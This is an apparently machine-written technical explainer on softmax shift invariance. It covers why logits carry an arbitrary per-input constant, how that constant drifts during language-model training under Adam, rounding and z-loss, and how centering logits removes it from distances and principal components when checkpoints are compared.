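# Softmax shift invariance and logit centering when training is analysed in function space

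## Why do logits contain an arbitrary constant, and where does it enter an analysis of training?

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes gives, for each input, one real number per class. These raw scores are the network's *logits*. A language model works in the same way: the input is a stretch of text, and the classes are all the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. Logits can be negative and have no fixed sum, so a function called *softmax* turns them into probabilities. Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. With $K$ classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, class $k$ receives the probability

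$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete et al., 2024) traces the softmax formula to statistical mechanics, where Ludwig Boltzmann introduced it in 1868 to turn energies into probabilities.

Adding the same number to all the logits of an input doesn't change the softmax probabilities, a property called *shift invariance*. The logits therefore contain an arbitrary constant that doesn't affect the network's predictions. The constant can still matter when analysing training, because some researchers compare a network's outputs at different moments by measuring distances between logits, and those distances include any change in the constant.

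### An example with three classes

Suppose a network sorts pictures into cats, dogs and birds, and gives one picture the logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

Training needs a measure of error. For classifiers and language models the usual one is the *cross-entropy loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If the picture shows a cat, the loss is $-\log 0.665 = 0.408$. In terms of the logits, with $c$ as the correct class, the loss is

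$$-z_c + \log \sum_{j} e^{z_j},$$

the form in which *The Z-loss* (2016), a paper on alternative losses for classifiers, sets it out. The second term is the *log-partition*.

Adding 5 to every logit gives 7, 6 and 5. The exponentials and their sum all grow by a factor of $e^5$, about 148, so the probabilities are still 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The loss also stays at 0.408, because its first term falls from −2 to −7 while the log-partition rises from 2.408 to 7.408.

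Scaling the logits, unlike adding the same constant to all of them, changes the probabilities. Doubling the original logits gives 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, a much more confident prediction. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, which doubling widens.

### Why there is one constant and no other freedom

The general proof that a shift changes nothing takes one line. Adding $a$ to every logit puts the same factor above and below the fraction bar, where it cancels:

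$$\frac{e^{z_k + a}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + a}} = \frac{e^{a} e^{z_k}}{e^{a} \sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_k.$$

The converse matters just as much here. Suppose two sets of logits, $z$ and $z'$, give identical probabilities. For any two classes $j$ and $k$, dividing one probability by the other removes the shared denominator, which leaves $p_j / p_k = e^{z_j - z_k}$. Taking logarithms,

$$z_j - z_k = \log \frac{p_j}{p_k} = z'_j - z'_k,$$

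and therefore $z'_j - z_j = z'_k - z_k$. The gap between the two sets is the same for class $j$ as for class $k$. Since that holds for every pair of classes, a single number separates $z'$ from $z$. (The logarithms always exist, because softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero.)

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) prove in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* that two tables of logits, with one row per text and one column per token, give the same predictions exactly when they differ by a constant added to each row. The constant can vary from row to row. So if two versions of a network give the same probabilities on every input, their logits can differ only by one constant per input.

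### One free number per input and checkpoint

The arbitrary constant can arise in the last layer of a typical language model, which multiplies an internal vector $h$, which depends on the input, by a matrix with one row of weights per token. Subtracting the same vector $v$ from every row lowers every logit by $v \cdot h$. This amount is the same for all tokens but varies from input to input. The altered network gives the same probabilities as the original, so an observer can't tell from them which of the two sets of weights was used.

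Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, tested this on current models, including Phi-4-mini, Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5. After they subtracted a shared vector from all rows, the predictions matched the originals to within a KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) of about $10^{-9}$. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports a smaller but stricter test on a random ten-class output layer. Across 100 rewritten versions of the layer and 1,000 internal vectors, no probability changed by more than $3.43 \times 10^{-14}$, which is rounding error.

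Kadav and colleagues also show that the choice between equivalent versions can greatly affect an operation that works on the raw numbers. They wanted to store the last layer's weights in only four bits each. With simple rounding, the compressed Phi-4-mini had a KL divergence of 1.23 from the original. Shifting the rows first, which changed no prediction of the uncompressed model, cut that to 0.351. Rounding, like a distance calculation, depends on the numbers themselves and not just on the probabilities.

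Gemma 4 is the one exception in their set. It passes each score through a flattening function (*soft-capping*) before softmax, so shifting the weights no longer shifts all the scores that enter softmax equally, and the predictions change unless a correction restores the missing amount. Adding a constant to all the scores after capping still has no effect, because softmax itself remains shift-invariant.

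A *checkpoint* is a copy of the network saved at one moment of training. The weights differ between checkpoints, so the constant can too. With $T$ checkpoints and $N$ inputs, there are $T \times N$ constants that don't affect any probability or loss. For example, 100 checkpoints and 512 inputs give 51,200 constants. A language model produces a separate set of logits at every position, so a text of 1,024 tokens contributes up to 1,024 constants per checkpoint.

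The constant is arbitrary in the sense that the network would behave identically if the constant had any other value. It is not random, because a checkpoint's weights determine its logits.

### How an analysis of checkpoints works

A network can have millions or billions of weights, and very different weights can produce the same behaviour. Many researchers therefore describe each checkpoint by its outputs, an approach called analysis in *function space*. The procedure has five steps.

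1. Choose a *probe set*, a fixed collection of $N$ inputs.
2. Run every checkpoint on the whole probe set and write its outputs in one long row, with $K$ numbers for each input.
3. Stack the rows into the *output matrix*, which has $T$ rows (one per checkpoint) and $N \times K$ columns (one per pair of input and class).
4. Subtract from each column its average over the checkpoints. This is *checkpoint-mean removal*.
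5. Compute the distances between rows, the principal components, or both.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They took 16 predictions from each of 512 probe sequences, so each checkpoint became a row of 8,192 numbers. They then stacked the rows from many networks into one matrix to compare whole training runs.

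The distance in step 5 is normally the Euclidean one. If $z_{t,i,k}$ is the logit that checkpoint $t$ gives to class $k$ on input $i$, then

$$D(s,t)^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( z_{s,i,k} - z_{t,i,k} \right)^2.$$

*Principal component analysis* finds the main directions of change. Each checkpoint can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per column of the output matrix, so that training traces a path through the space. The first principal component is the direction along which the points spread out most. The second is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the columns, as *Multivariate Analysis of Functional Metagenomes*, a paper on statistical methods for genetic data, explains. Researchers usually plot the path along only the first two or three components.

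*Explained variance* is the share of the total squared spread that lies along one component. In practice, singular value decomposition finds the components and gives each one a singular value. A component's share is its singular value squared, divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, obtained shares of 56%, 15% and 7% for the first three components of a small language model's path. Carroll and colleagues put many training runs in one matrix and obtained a combined share of 27.5% for the first two components.

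A direction with a high share accounts for much of the movement in the matrix, but that movement may have nothing to do with predictions, because the calculation treats all variation in the columns alike.

### Equal predictions at any distance

The three-class example is enough to show the problem. Take one probe input and three checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Logits (cat, dog, bird) | Probabilities | Loss if the picture shows a cat |
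|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.408 |
| B | 7, 6, 5 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.408 |
| C | 0, 1, 2 | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 | 2.408 |

Checkpoints A and B make the same prediction, and C makes the opposite one. But the raw-logit distance from A to B is $5\sqrt{3}$, or 8.66, while the distance from A to C is only 2.83, so grouping the checkpoints by this distance would put A with C.

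The error can be arbitrarily large. If B's logits were 1,002, 1,001 and 1,000, its distance from A would be 1,732, even though the probabilities would still be identical. In general, if two checkpoints agree in every probability and their constants differ by $a_i$ on input $i$, the distance between them is $\sqrt{K \sum_i a_i^2}$. This distance grows with the square root of the number of classes, $K$, so even small shifts can produce large errors in language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a shift of 0.1 on a single input creates a distance of 22.4.

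The constant distorts principal components in the same way. The total squared spread of A, B and C around their mean is 55.3, of which 50 comes from the constant raising all three logits together. The first component explains 93% of the variance and points within about 10 degrees of that direction. If B had the same constant as A, the two points would coincide and the total spread would drop to 5.3. A single component would then explain all of it, and would represent the trade-off between "cat" and "bird", which is the only difference between these checkpoints' predictions.

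### What a shift changes and what it leaves alone

| Quantity | Effect of adding $a$ to all $K$ logits of one input at one checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Probabilities | None |
| Difference between two logits | None; it equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities |
| Ranking of the classes, and so the top prediction | None |
| Cross-entropy loss | None |
| Squared Euclidean norm of the logits | Changes by $2a\sum_k z_k + K a^2$ |
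| Squared distance to another checkpoint | Changes by $2a\sum_k d_k + K a^2$, where $d_k$ is the original difference in logit $k$ |
| Covariances between columns of the output matrix | Change, in general, for all $K$ columns of that input |

A shift can also reduce the distance between two checkpoints, because one term in the distance formula can be negative. This can hide part of a real difference between them, but not all of it, because if the distance is zero, the logits are equal and so are the probabilities.

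Covariances change because a constant that varies over training shifts all $K$ columns of an input by the same amount. Columns that were nearly uncorrelated then look correlated, and principal component analysis is designed to find such joint movement.

Some studies of checkpoints don't have this problem. Carroll and colleagues trained their networks to predict real numbers and scored them by squared error, the square of the gap between the prediction and the true value. The output of such a network is its prediction, so adding 5 to an output that was exactly right gives a wrong answer with a squared error of 25. The network therefore has no free constant, and distances between its raw outputs always reflect differences in what it predicts. Hoogland and colleagues applied the same method to a regression model with squared error and a language model with softmax and cross-entropy, and only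 the language model has a free constant. Recording losses instead of logits also avoids the problem. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a principal component analysis of language models in which each row holds the loss on one token from each of many texts. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the loss, so the constant never enters the matrix.

Checkpoint-mean removal, which subtracts each column's average over checkpoints, does not fully remove the arbitrary constant from raw logits, because the constant is shared by all the classes for one input at one checkpoint. The subtraction leaves pairwise distances unchanged, since both rows lose the same amount in each column. It does remove from the principal components the part of each input's constant that stays fixed throughout training, which already cancels in the distances. After mean removal, the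 constant therefore affects the distances and components only if it changes during training, however large it is.

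## Does the constant change during training?

The constant can change during training, and in language models it often changes a lot, even though changing it does not affect the cross-entropy loss. How much it changes depends on the optimizer, the regularization and the architecture.

Tracking the constant requires a number that rises by $a$ whenever all of an input's logits rise by $a$. The simplest choice is the mean of the input's logits over all classes, called the *common component*. For example, adding 5 to each of the logits 2, 1 and 0 raises their common component from 1 to 6.

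### The gradient sums to zero

Gradient descent changes each quantity in proportion to minus the slope of the loss. For cross-entropy, the slope with respect to the logit of class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k,$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The $p_k$ is the derivative of the log-partition, and the $-y_k$ comes from the term $-z_c$. The probabilities sum to one and so do the labels, so the slopes sum to zero.

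For the picture of a cat with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the slopes are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090. A gradient step on the logits themselves would raise the "cat" logit by as much as it lowers the "dog" and "bird" logits combined, so the common component would stay at 1. Label smoothing, which replaces the labels 1 and 0 with softer targets such as 0.9 and 0.05, doesn't change this, because the targets still sum to one.

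*Weak-Driven Learning* (2026), a paper on training with the mixed logits of a weak and a strong model, shows that the second derivative of the loss is also zero along the direction that raises all logits equally. So if something else changes the common component, cross-entropy will not reverse the change.

### Gradient descent conserves the average row

Training changes the logits by updating the weights. The final layer usually computes $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, where $h$ is the internal vector for the input (its *features*), $w_k$ is the row of weights for class $k$ and $b_k$ is a bias, which many language models leave out. The gradient for row $w_k$ is $(p_k - y_k)\,h$, and these gradients also sum to zero over the classes. A step of gradient descent therefore changes the individual rows but not their average, $\bar w$, or the average bias, $\bar b$.

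*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives this as one of several conservation laws, each of which follows from a change to the weights that does not change the loss. It proves the laws for infinitely small steps and shows that finite steps can break them. The law for the average row still holds for finite steps, because every step adds exactly zero to the sum of the rows. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows that it also holds, with or without momentum, for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a random batch of data at each step.

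Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at each step, so it also shrinks the average row $\bar w$. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, plain gradient descent multiplies $\bar w$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$ per step. Kunin and colleagues trained an image classifier with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 10^{-4}$. With those settings and no momentum, the average row would fall to 37% of its initial length after 100,000 steps.

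### The common component can still move

Averaging the formula for the logits over all classes gives the common component $m$ of an input $x$ at time $t$:

$$m_t(x) = \bar w_t \cdot h_t(x) + \bar b_t.$$

The common component can change during training even if $\bar w$ and $\bar b$ stay fixed, because training also adjusts the earlier layers, which changes the features. For example, if $\bar w = (0.5, 0)$, there is no bias, and the features of one input go from $(1, 2)$ to $(4, 2)$, the common component rises from 0.5 to 2.

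This movement is a side effect, because $\bar w$ drops out of the gradient for the features, $\sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,w_k$. The coefficients $p_k - y_k$ sum to zero, so subtracting $\bar w$ from every row leaves the gradient unchanged. The features can still move along $\bar w$, either because the centered rows $w_k - \bar w$ have a component in that direction or because a weight change made for one input alters the features of another.

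The constant has less room to change when there are more classes. If the rows for $K$ classes start as independent random vectors, their average is shorter than a typical row by a factor of about $\sqrt K$, which is roughly 3 for ten classes and 224 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Under plain SGD, a large language model would therefore start with a tiny average row and keep it.

### When the common component stays fixed

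In one idealized setting the common component doesn't move at all. Jacot and others showed in 2018, as Kunin and colleagues recount, that an infinitely wide network behaves during training as if it were linear in its weights. A fixed function $\Theta(x, x')$, the *kernel*, then describes how much a training step on input $x'$ changes the output for input $x$. If the kernel acts identically and separately on each class, the logits follow

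$$\frac{d z_k(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i \Theta(x, x_i)\,\big(p_k(x_i) - y_k(x_i)\big),$$

where the sum runs over the training inputs. Adding this up over the classes gives zero on the right-hand side, because the slopes sum to zero for each training input and all classes share the same $\Theta$. The common component of every input keeps its initial value, including inputs that are not in the training set.

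The constant stays exactly fixed in the practical case where only the final layer is trained on frozen features, since neither $\bar w$ nor $h$ changes. In an ordinary network, training also changes the earlier layers, which all the classes share. A step that raises the logit for "cat" changes the features, which also affect the logits for "dog" and "bird". The kernel then needs a separate entry for every pair of classes, and the logit changes no longer have to sum to zero across classes.

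### Adam moves the average row

Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradient. This division breaks the conservation law. Suppose that, for one coordinate of the features, the gradients for three tokens are −0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, which sum to zero. On its first step, Adam divides each gradient by its own size, so one weight rises by $\eta$, the other two fall by $\eta$, and their average falls by $\eta/3$.

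The imbalance persists because token frequencies are uneven. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that Adam's running average of the squared gradient is roughly proportional to how often a token occurs. Rare tokens therefore get much larger updates, relative to their gradients, than common ones. Their remedy, *Coupled Adam*, replaces each token's running average with the mean over the whole vocabulary, so all rows have the same effective learning rate and the updates sum to zero again.

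They trained GPT-2-style models with each optimizer, three times per setting. For the smallest model, with 125 million weights, the length of the average row at the end of training was:

| Training tokens | Adam | Coupled Adam | SGD with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 1.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 10 billion | 1.58 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 20 billion | 2.14 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

After training with Adam on 20 billion tokens, the average row was 82% as long as a typical individual row, so most rows shared a large component. The average row was also longer after longer training, which suggests that it will differ between checkpoints from the same run.

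*Tied embeddings* are a second cause of drift. Many language models use one matrix both as the final layer and as the table that turns input tokens into vectors. Each row then also gets a gradient from its use at the input, and these gradients need not sum to zero. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect, but didn't test, that this caused the remaining drift in their largest model, which has 2.6 billion weights. After 210 billion tokens, its average row had a length of 0.49 with Coupled Adam and 0.96 with Adam. The small SGD models also had tied embeddings but barely drifted, so tying doesn't always have a large effect.

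### Rounding errors can break the zero sum

The slopes sum to zero in exact arithmetic, but rounding on a computer can make their sum nonzero. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rounding can cause a runaway drift in networks that train for a long time without weight decay.

The usual 32-bit format stores about seven significant digits. When the correct class's logit exceeds all the others by more than about 16, rounding removes the other classes' contribution to the log-partition. The computed probability of the correct class is then exactly 1 and its slope exactly 0, a state called *softmax collapse*. The computed slopes of the wrong classes are tiny but still positive. With two classes and a gap of 17, for example, the true slopes are about $-4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $+4 \times 10^{-8}$, but the computed ones are 0 and $+4 \times 10^{-8}$.

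The sum is now slightly positive at every step, so gradient descent moves the average row away from the average feature vector, which in turn moves the features away from the average row. Liu and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the geometry of a fully trained classifier, both vectors grow exponentially and end up pointing in opposite directions. Their product $\bar w \cdot h$ becomes increasingly negative and lowers all the logits, even that of the correct class.

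Liu and colleagues trained several architectures with Adam on division modulo 97 and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The cosine similarity between the two vectors did approach −1. The growth ended in a sudden jump in the loss, after which the logits quickly returned to their earlier size and the cycle could begin again. Earlier researchers had named these repeated spikes the *Slingshot* mechanism and attributed them to the optimizer. On CIFAR-10, spikes occurred in all five runs of each of four architectures. They did not occur with ResNet18, in which the probability of the wrong classes shrank too fast for the feedback to build up.

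Two interventions provide strong evidence that rounding causes the spikes. Computing only the loss in 64-bit precision removed them. Subtracting the mean from the computed slopes, which restores the zero sum and changes nothing else, also removed them.

Most of these image runs used the whole training set at every step, which is unusual in practice. With batches of 256 images, one of the networks had no spikes, but its logits still grew rapidly, and about half of its samples were in softmax collapse after a million steps. Subtracting the average row slowed the logit growth substantially, so the constant can drift even when the loss curve is smooth.

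### How far do language models drift?

Liu and colleagues also trained a GPT-style model with 110 million weights on web text, without weight decay or tied embeddings. After 100,000 steps the mean logit was 183. The model has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, so by the distance formula, two checkpoints with identical predictions would be about 41,000 apart on a single input if their logits differed by a constant 183.

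With the loss in 64-bit precision, the mean logit rose even further, to 498, so rounding did not cause the drift, even though about 3% of the tokens in each step were in softmax collapse. Liu and colleagues think that uneven token frequencies lengthen the average row $\bar w$ and that the features then grow in the same direction, which raises all the logits. Rounding errors partly counteract this drift. Removing the average row stabilized the logits, which supports the part of the explanation that concerns $\bar w$.

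The most systematic comparison comes from Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*. They trained models of five sizes, from 16 to 221 million weights, at seven learning rates, with and without tied embeddings. For each of these 70 combinations they compared an unmodified model with five ways of controlling the logits. The mean logit behaved as follows in the untied models:

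| Method | Mean logit |
|---|---|
| No control | Diverges at high learning rates |
| Weight decay | Diverges at high learning rates, slightly less |
| Z-loss (a penalty on the log-partition) | Stays bounded, at negative values |
| Soft-capping | Stays bounded, at negative values |
| Penalty on the squared length of $\bar w$ | Stays near zero |
| Subtracting $\bar w$ from every row after each step | Zero |

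Adam's effect can be strong enough to overcome weight decay. The decay multiplied the weights by 0.9999 at each of 100,000 steps, which alone would have shrunk the initial average row about 22,000-fold. The mean logit still diverged because Adam kept adding to the average row.

Stollenwerk and colleagues subtracted $\bar w$ after each step, which they call *μ-centering*. This doesn't change any prediction, but it made training more stable. They measured how much the final loss increased, on average, when the learning rate was not the best one. For the largest untied model, the increase was 0.412 with no intervention, 0.109 with z-loss and 0.061 with μ-centering.

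A shift that doesn't change the softmax output can still affect stability, because small differences between large numbers are stored less precisely. Stollenwerk and colleagues give the example of eleven logits, one equal to 128.5 and the rest to 128. The class with the larger logit should have a probability of 0.142. The 16-bit format common in training rounds 128.5 to 128, which lowers this probability to 0.091. Without the shared 128, the logits would be 0.5 and 0, which the same format stores exactly.

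Older reports described a drift in the opposite direction. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman and colleagues, 2023) reported that the logits of a model with 2.4 million weights became very negative towards the end of training at a learning rate of 0.1. Liu and colleagues could not reproduce this with two software frameworks. The logits of their own language models drifted upwards, and they suspect that the earlier result depended on particular hardware or on details that the 2023 paper didn't describe. Even the direction of the drift is therefore hard to predict.

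### Z-loss holds the log-partition in place

Many developers add a penalty that acts directly on the constant. *Z-loss* is the squared log-partition times a small coefficient $\lambda$ (here the strength of the penalty, not of weight decay):

$$L_z = \lambda\,(\log Z)^2, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the language model OLMo 2, gives a z-loss coefficient of $10^{-4}$. *Purrception* (2025) describes an image generator whose larger versions became unstable late in training until its developers added z-loss with a coefficient of $10^{-5}$. This z-loss is unrelated to the loss function of the same name proposed in *The Z-loss*.

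The derivative of the z-loss penalty $\lambda(\log Z)^2$ with respect to logit $k$ is $2\lambda \log Z \cdot p_k$. Since the probabilities sum to one, these derivatives sum to $2\lambda \log Z$, which is zero only when $\log Z$ is zero. Kim (2026) notes in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the cross-entropy gradient unchanged but changes the z-loss gradient.

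The logits 2, 1, 0 and 7, 6, 5 have log-partitions of 2.408 and 7.408. With $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, the penalty is 0.00058 for the first set and 0.0055 for the second, and its derivatives with respect to the logits sum to 0.00048 and 0.0015. Both sums are positive, so a gradient step on the logits would lower their mean, by about three times as much for the second set.

A log-probability is a logit minus the log-partition. If z-loss keeps the log-partition near zero at every checkpoint, the raw logits nearly equal the log-probabilities, and most of the arbitrary constant is gone. The approximation still needs checking, because any remaining change in the log-partition shifts every class's logit by the same amount, and even a small shift adds up over a large vocabulary.

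The common component still changes under z-loss. When the log-partition is zero, the common component equals the mean log-probability, which depends on the prediction. It is −10.8 for a uniform prediction over 50,304 tokens and lower for any other prediction, which explains the negative means that Stollenwerk and colleagues measured. As a network learns to give most tokens very low probabilities, its common component falls. This change is no longer arbitrary, because it reflects a real change in the predictions.

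Other penalties have different targets. In a 2021 study of image classifiers, *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues included a penalty on the sum of the squared logits. Its derivatives with respect to the logits add up to a multiple of the common component, so the penalty pulls that component towards zero. Kim uses a version of z-loss that pulls the log-partition towards $\log K$ instead of zero. Logits that meet this target exceed the log-probabilities by $\log K$ at every checkpoint, and this constant cancels in distances between checkpoints.

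Knowing that a run used z-loss is not enough to know how its constant behaved, because implementations can differ. The OLMo 2 developers found that two implementations computed the same penalty but different gradients. The discrepancy did not affect cross-entropy loss or performance on other tasks, but as a precaution they retrained from the point where the two implementations diverged.

### Measuring the drift in a given run

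No general rule gives the size of the drift, so it has to be measured for each run. This is easy with raw logits, because one only has to average each probe input's logits at each checkpoint and plot the averages against training time. If the final layer's weights are available, the length of their average row $\bar w$ at each checkpoint helps to show whether the drift comes from that row or from the features.

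It is safest to compute and save the logits in at least 32-bit precision. Around a mean of 183, the common 16-bit training format can store only whole numbers, and removing the constant afterwards can't recover the differences lost to rounding.

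## What does subtracting each input's mean logit do?

Subtracting the mean from an input's logits removes the arbitrary constant without changing any prediction. In the earlier example, checkpoint A's logits of 2, 1, 0 and checkpoint B's logits of 7, 6, 5 both become 1, 0, −1. Two networks that assign the same probabilities to an input always have the same centered logits for it, because their raw logits differ only by a constant, which subtracting the mean removes.

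This step subtracts the mean over the $K$ classes of one input at one checkpoint, so it works along a row of the output matrix, whereas removing the checkpoint mean works down a column.

### The centering matrix

Let $\mathbf 1$ be the vector of $K$ ones. The common component of the logits $z$ is $m = \mathbf 1^\top z / K$, and the centered logits are

$$z - m\mathbf 1 = Cz, \qquad C = I - \frac{1}{K}\mathbf 1 \mathbf 1^\top.$$

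The *centering matrix* $C$ is the identity matrix minus a matrix whose entries are all $1/K$. For three classes, it has 2/3 on the diagonal and −1/3 everywhere else.

Because $C\mathbf 1 = 0$, adding a constant to all the logits leaves $Cz$ unchanged. Centering twice has the same effect as centering once ($C^2 = C$), and $C$ is symmetric, so $C$ is an orthogonal projection. It splits the logits into two orthogonal parts, $m\mathbf 1$ and $Cz$. The first does not affect the softmax output. The entries of $Cz$ sum to zero, so the centered logits of one input have $K - 1$ degrees of freedom.

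The right angle also makes the centered logits the shortest of all the logit vectors that give the same prediction. By Pythagoras's theorem,

$$\lVert z + a\mathbf 1 \rVert^2 = \lVert Cz \rVert^2 + K(m + a)^2,$$

and the last term vanishes only when $a = -m$. The squared length is 5 for checkpoint A and 110 for B, but 2 for the centered logits that they share.

Applying μ-centering to the final layer's weights and subtracting the average bias from every bias centers the logits for every input at once. If the model uses soft-capping, the mean has to be subtracted from each input's capped logits instead.

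### Centered logits from log-probabilities

Centering the log-probabilities gives exactly the same numbers as centering the logits. The two differ only by the log-partition, which is the same for every class and so disappears:

$$C \log p = C(z - \log Z \, \mathbf 1) = Cz.$$

For checkpoint A, the log-probabilities are −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408. Their mean is −1.408, and subtracting it gives 1, 0 and −1 again.

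Researchers can therefore recover centered logits even if they saved only log-probabilities or a company's interface returns only those. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses this to identify which model produced an output. In most language models, a normalization step before the final layer confines the logits to a high-dimensional ellipsoid specific to the model's weights, and the centered logits still lie on an ellipsoid. The method distinguished four open models from one another. It also distinguished OLMo 2 from its second-to-last checkpoint, so differences between neighbouring checkpoints remain after centering.

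Recovering the centered logits requires the log-probabilities of all $K$ classes. A file with log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens doesn't determine the mean over the vocabulary.

### The centered log-ratio transform

Statisticians arrived at the same operation by a different route. *Compositional data* are measurements in which only the relative sizes matter, as *An Explicit Link between Extreme Value Theory and Compositional Data Analysis* (2026) explains. The shares of different minerals in a rock are an example. In 1982 John Aitchison proposed transforming such shares into ordinary vectors and then applying standard methods to them, according to *Perturbation-based Effect Measures for Compositional Data* (2023). A popular version is the *centered log-ratio transform*, which divides each share by the geometric mean of all the shares and takes the logarithm:

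$$\operatorname{clr}(p)_k = \log \frac{p_k}{g(p)}, \qquad g(p) = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{K} p_j\Big)^{1/K}.$$

The logarithm of the geometric mean is the mean of the log-probabilities, so $\operatorname{clr}(p) = C\log p = Cz$. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) writes out the same cancellation for attention scores in a language model, which also pass through softmax. For checkpoint A, the geometric mean of the probabilities is 0.245. Dividing each probability by it gives 2.72, 1 and 0.37, whose logarithms are 1, 0 and −1.

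Softmax inverts the transform, as *Simulation of Multivariate Extremes* (2025) notes. Every vector that sums to zero is therefore the centered logits of exactly one prediction, and vector arithmetic on centered logits always gives a valid prediction. In the terms of *Estimators from Convex Geometries of the Simplex* (2026), adding two centered vectors corresponds to multiplying the probabilities class by class and rescaling them to sum to one. The midpoint between two checkpoints depends on whether we average centered logits or probabilities, and both choices are valid. Averaging the centered logits of checkpoints A and C gives 0, 0, 0, a uniform prediction, while averaging their probabilities gives 0.378, 0.245 and 0.378.

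The *Aitchison distance* between two predictions is the Euclidean distance between their centered log-ratios, and hence between their centered logits. It also has a form that doesn't mention any mean:

$$d_A(p, q)^2 = \frac1K \sum_{i<j} \big[ \log(p_i/p_j) - \log(q_i/q_j) \big]^2.$$

This version compares the two predictions on the ratio of every pair of classes, with the same weight for each pair.

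### How much of a raw distance comes from the constant?

Take one input and let $\delta = z_s - z_t$ be the difference between its logits at checkpoints $s$ and $t$. The mean of $\delta$ is the change in the common component, $m_s - m_t$. Splitting $\delta$ into its mean and the rest gives

$$\lVert \delta \rVert^2 = \lVert C\delta \rVert^2 + K (m_s - m_t)^2.$$

There is no cross term, because the entries of $C\delta$ sum to zero. The squared raw distance is therefore the squared centered distance plus $K$ times the squared change in the common component. For the three checkpoints in the example:

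| Pair | Squared raw distance | Squared centered distance | $K$ × squared change in common component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| A and C | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| B and C | 83 | 8 | 75 |

After centering, A and B coincide, and both are $\sqrt 8 \approx 2.83$ from C. The same identity holds for each input in a probe set, and the terms add up over the inputs.

The centered distance is the smallest raw distance that can be reached by adding a constant to each input's logits. It therefore can't exceed the raw distance, and it limits how much of a real difference such a shift can hide.

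Dividing both terms by $K$ shows when the constant dominates. Let $r$ be the root-mean-square change in the centered logits. The constant's share of the squared raw distance is then

$$\frac{(m_s - m_t)^2}{(m_s - m_t)^2 + r^2},$$

in which the number of classes no longer appears. If the centered logits change by 1 and the mean changes by 3, the constant makes up 90% of the squared distance. In the GPT-style model that Liu and colleagues trained, the mean logit ended at 183. If it began near zero and the centered logits changed by 10 in the meantime, the constant's share would be 99.7%.

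Changes in single logits have the same problem. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) disable individual attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Later parts of the network often compensate, which they call *self-repair*. They measure it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributed 0.5 and disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the repair is about 0.3. If the rest of the network also raised every logit by 0.1, the raw logit would fall by only 0.1 and the repair would appear to be 0.4, although the predictions would be the same. Rushing and Nanda center the logits to rule this out.

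### Centered distance and KL divergence

The KL divergence, $\sum_k p_k \log(p_k/q_k)$, is the more familiar way to compare predictions. It does not change when you add a constant to all of an input's logits, but a small KL divergence does not guarantee a small distance between centered logits.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, studied whether models with similar predictions also have similar internal vectors. Their *logit distance* is the square root of the average, over inputs, of the squared distance between the two models' centered logits. When the $N$ inputs of a probe set are weighted equally, it equals the centered version of $D(s,t)$ divided by $\sqrt N$. They prove that it is a metric, meaning that it is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality, and is zero only when the two models give the same predictions, except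 possibly on a set of inputs with probability zero. For a single input, it equals the Aitchison distance.

In one direction, the relation to the KL divergence always holds:

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \ge 2\, d_{\text{KL}},$$

where $d_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence averaged over inputs. Two checkpoints with nearly equal centered logits must therefore make nearly equal predictions. The other direction needs a floor under the probabilities. If both models give every class a probability of at least $\tau$ on every input, and $\tau$ is below 1/3, then

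$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4 (\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\text{KL}}.$$

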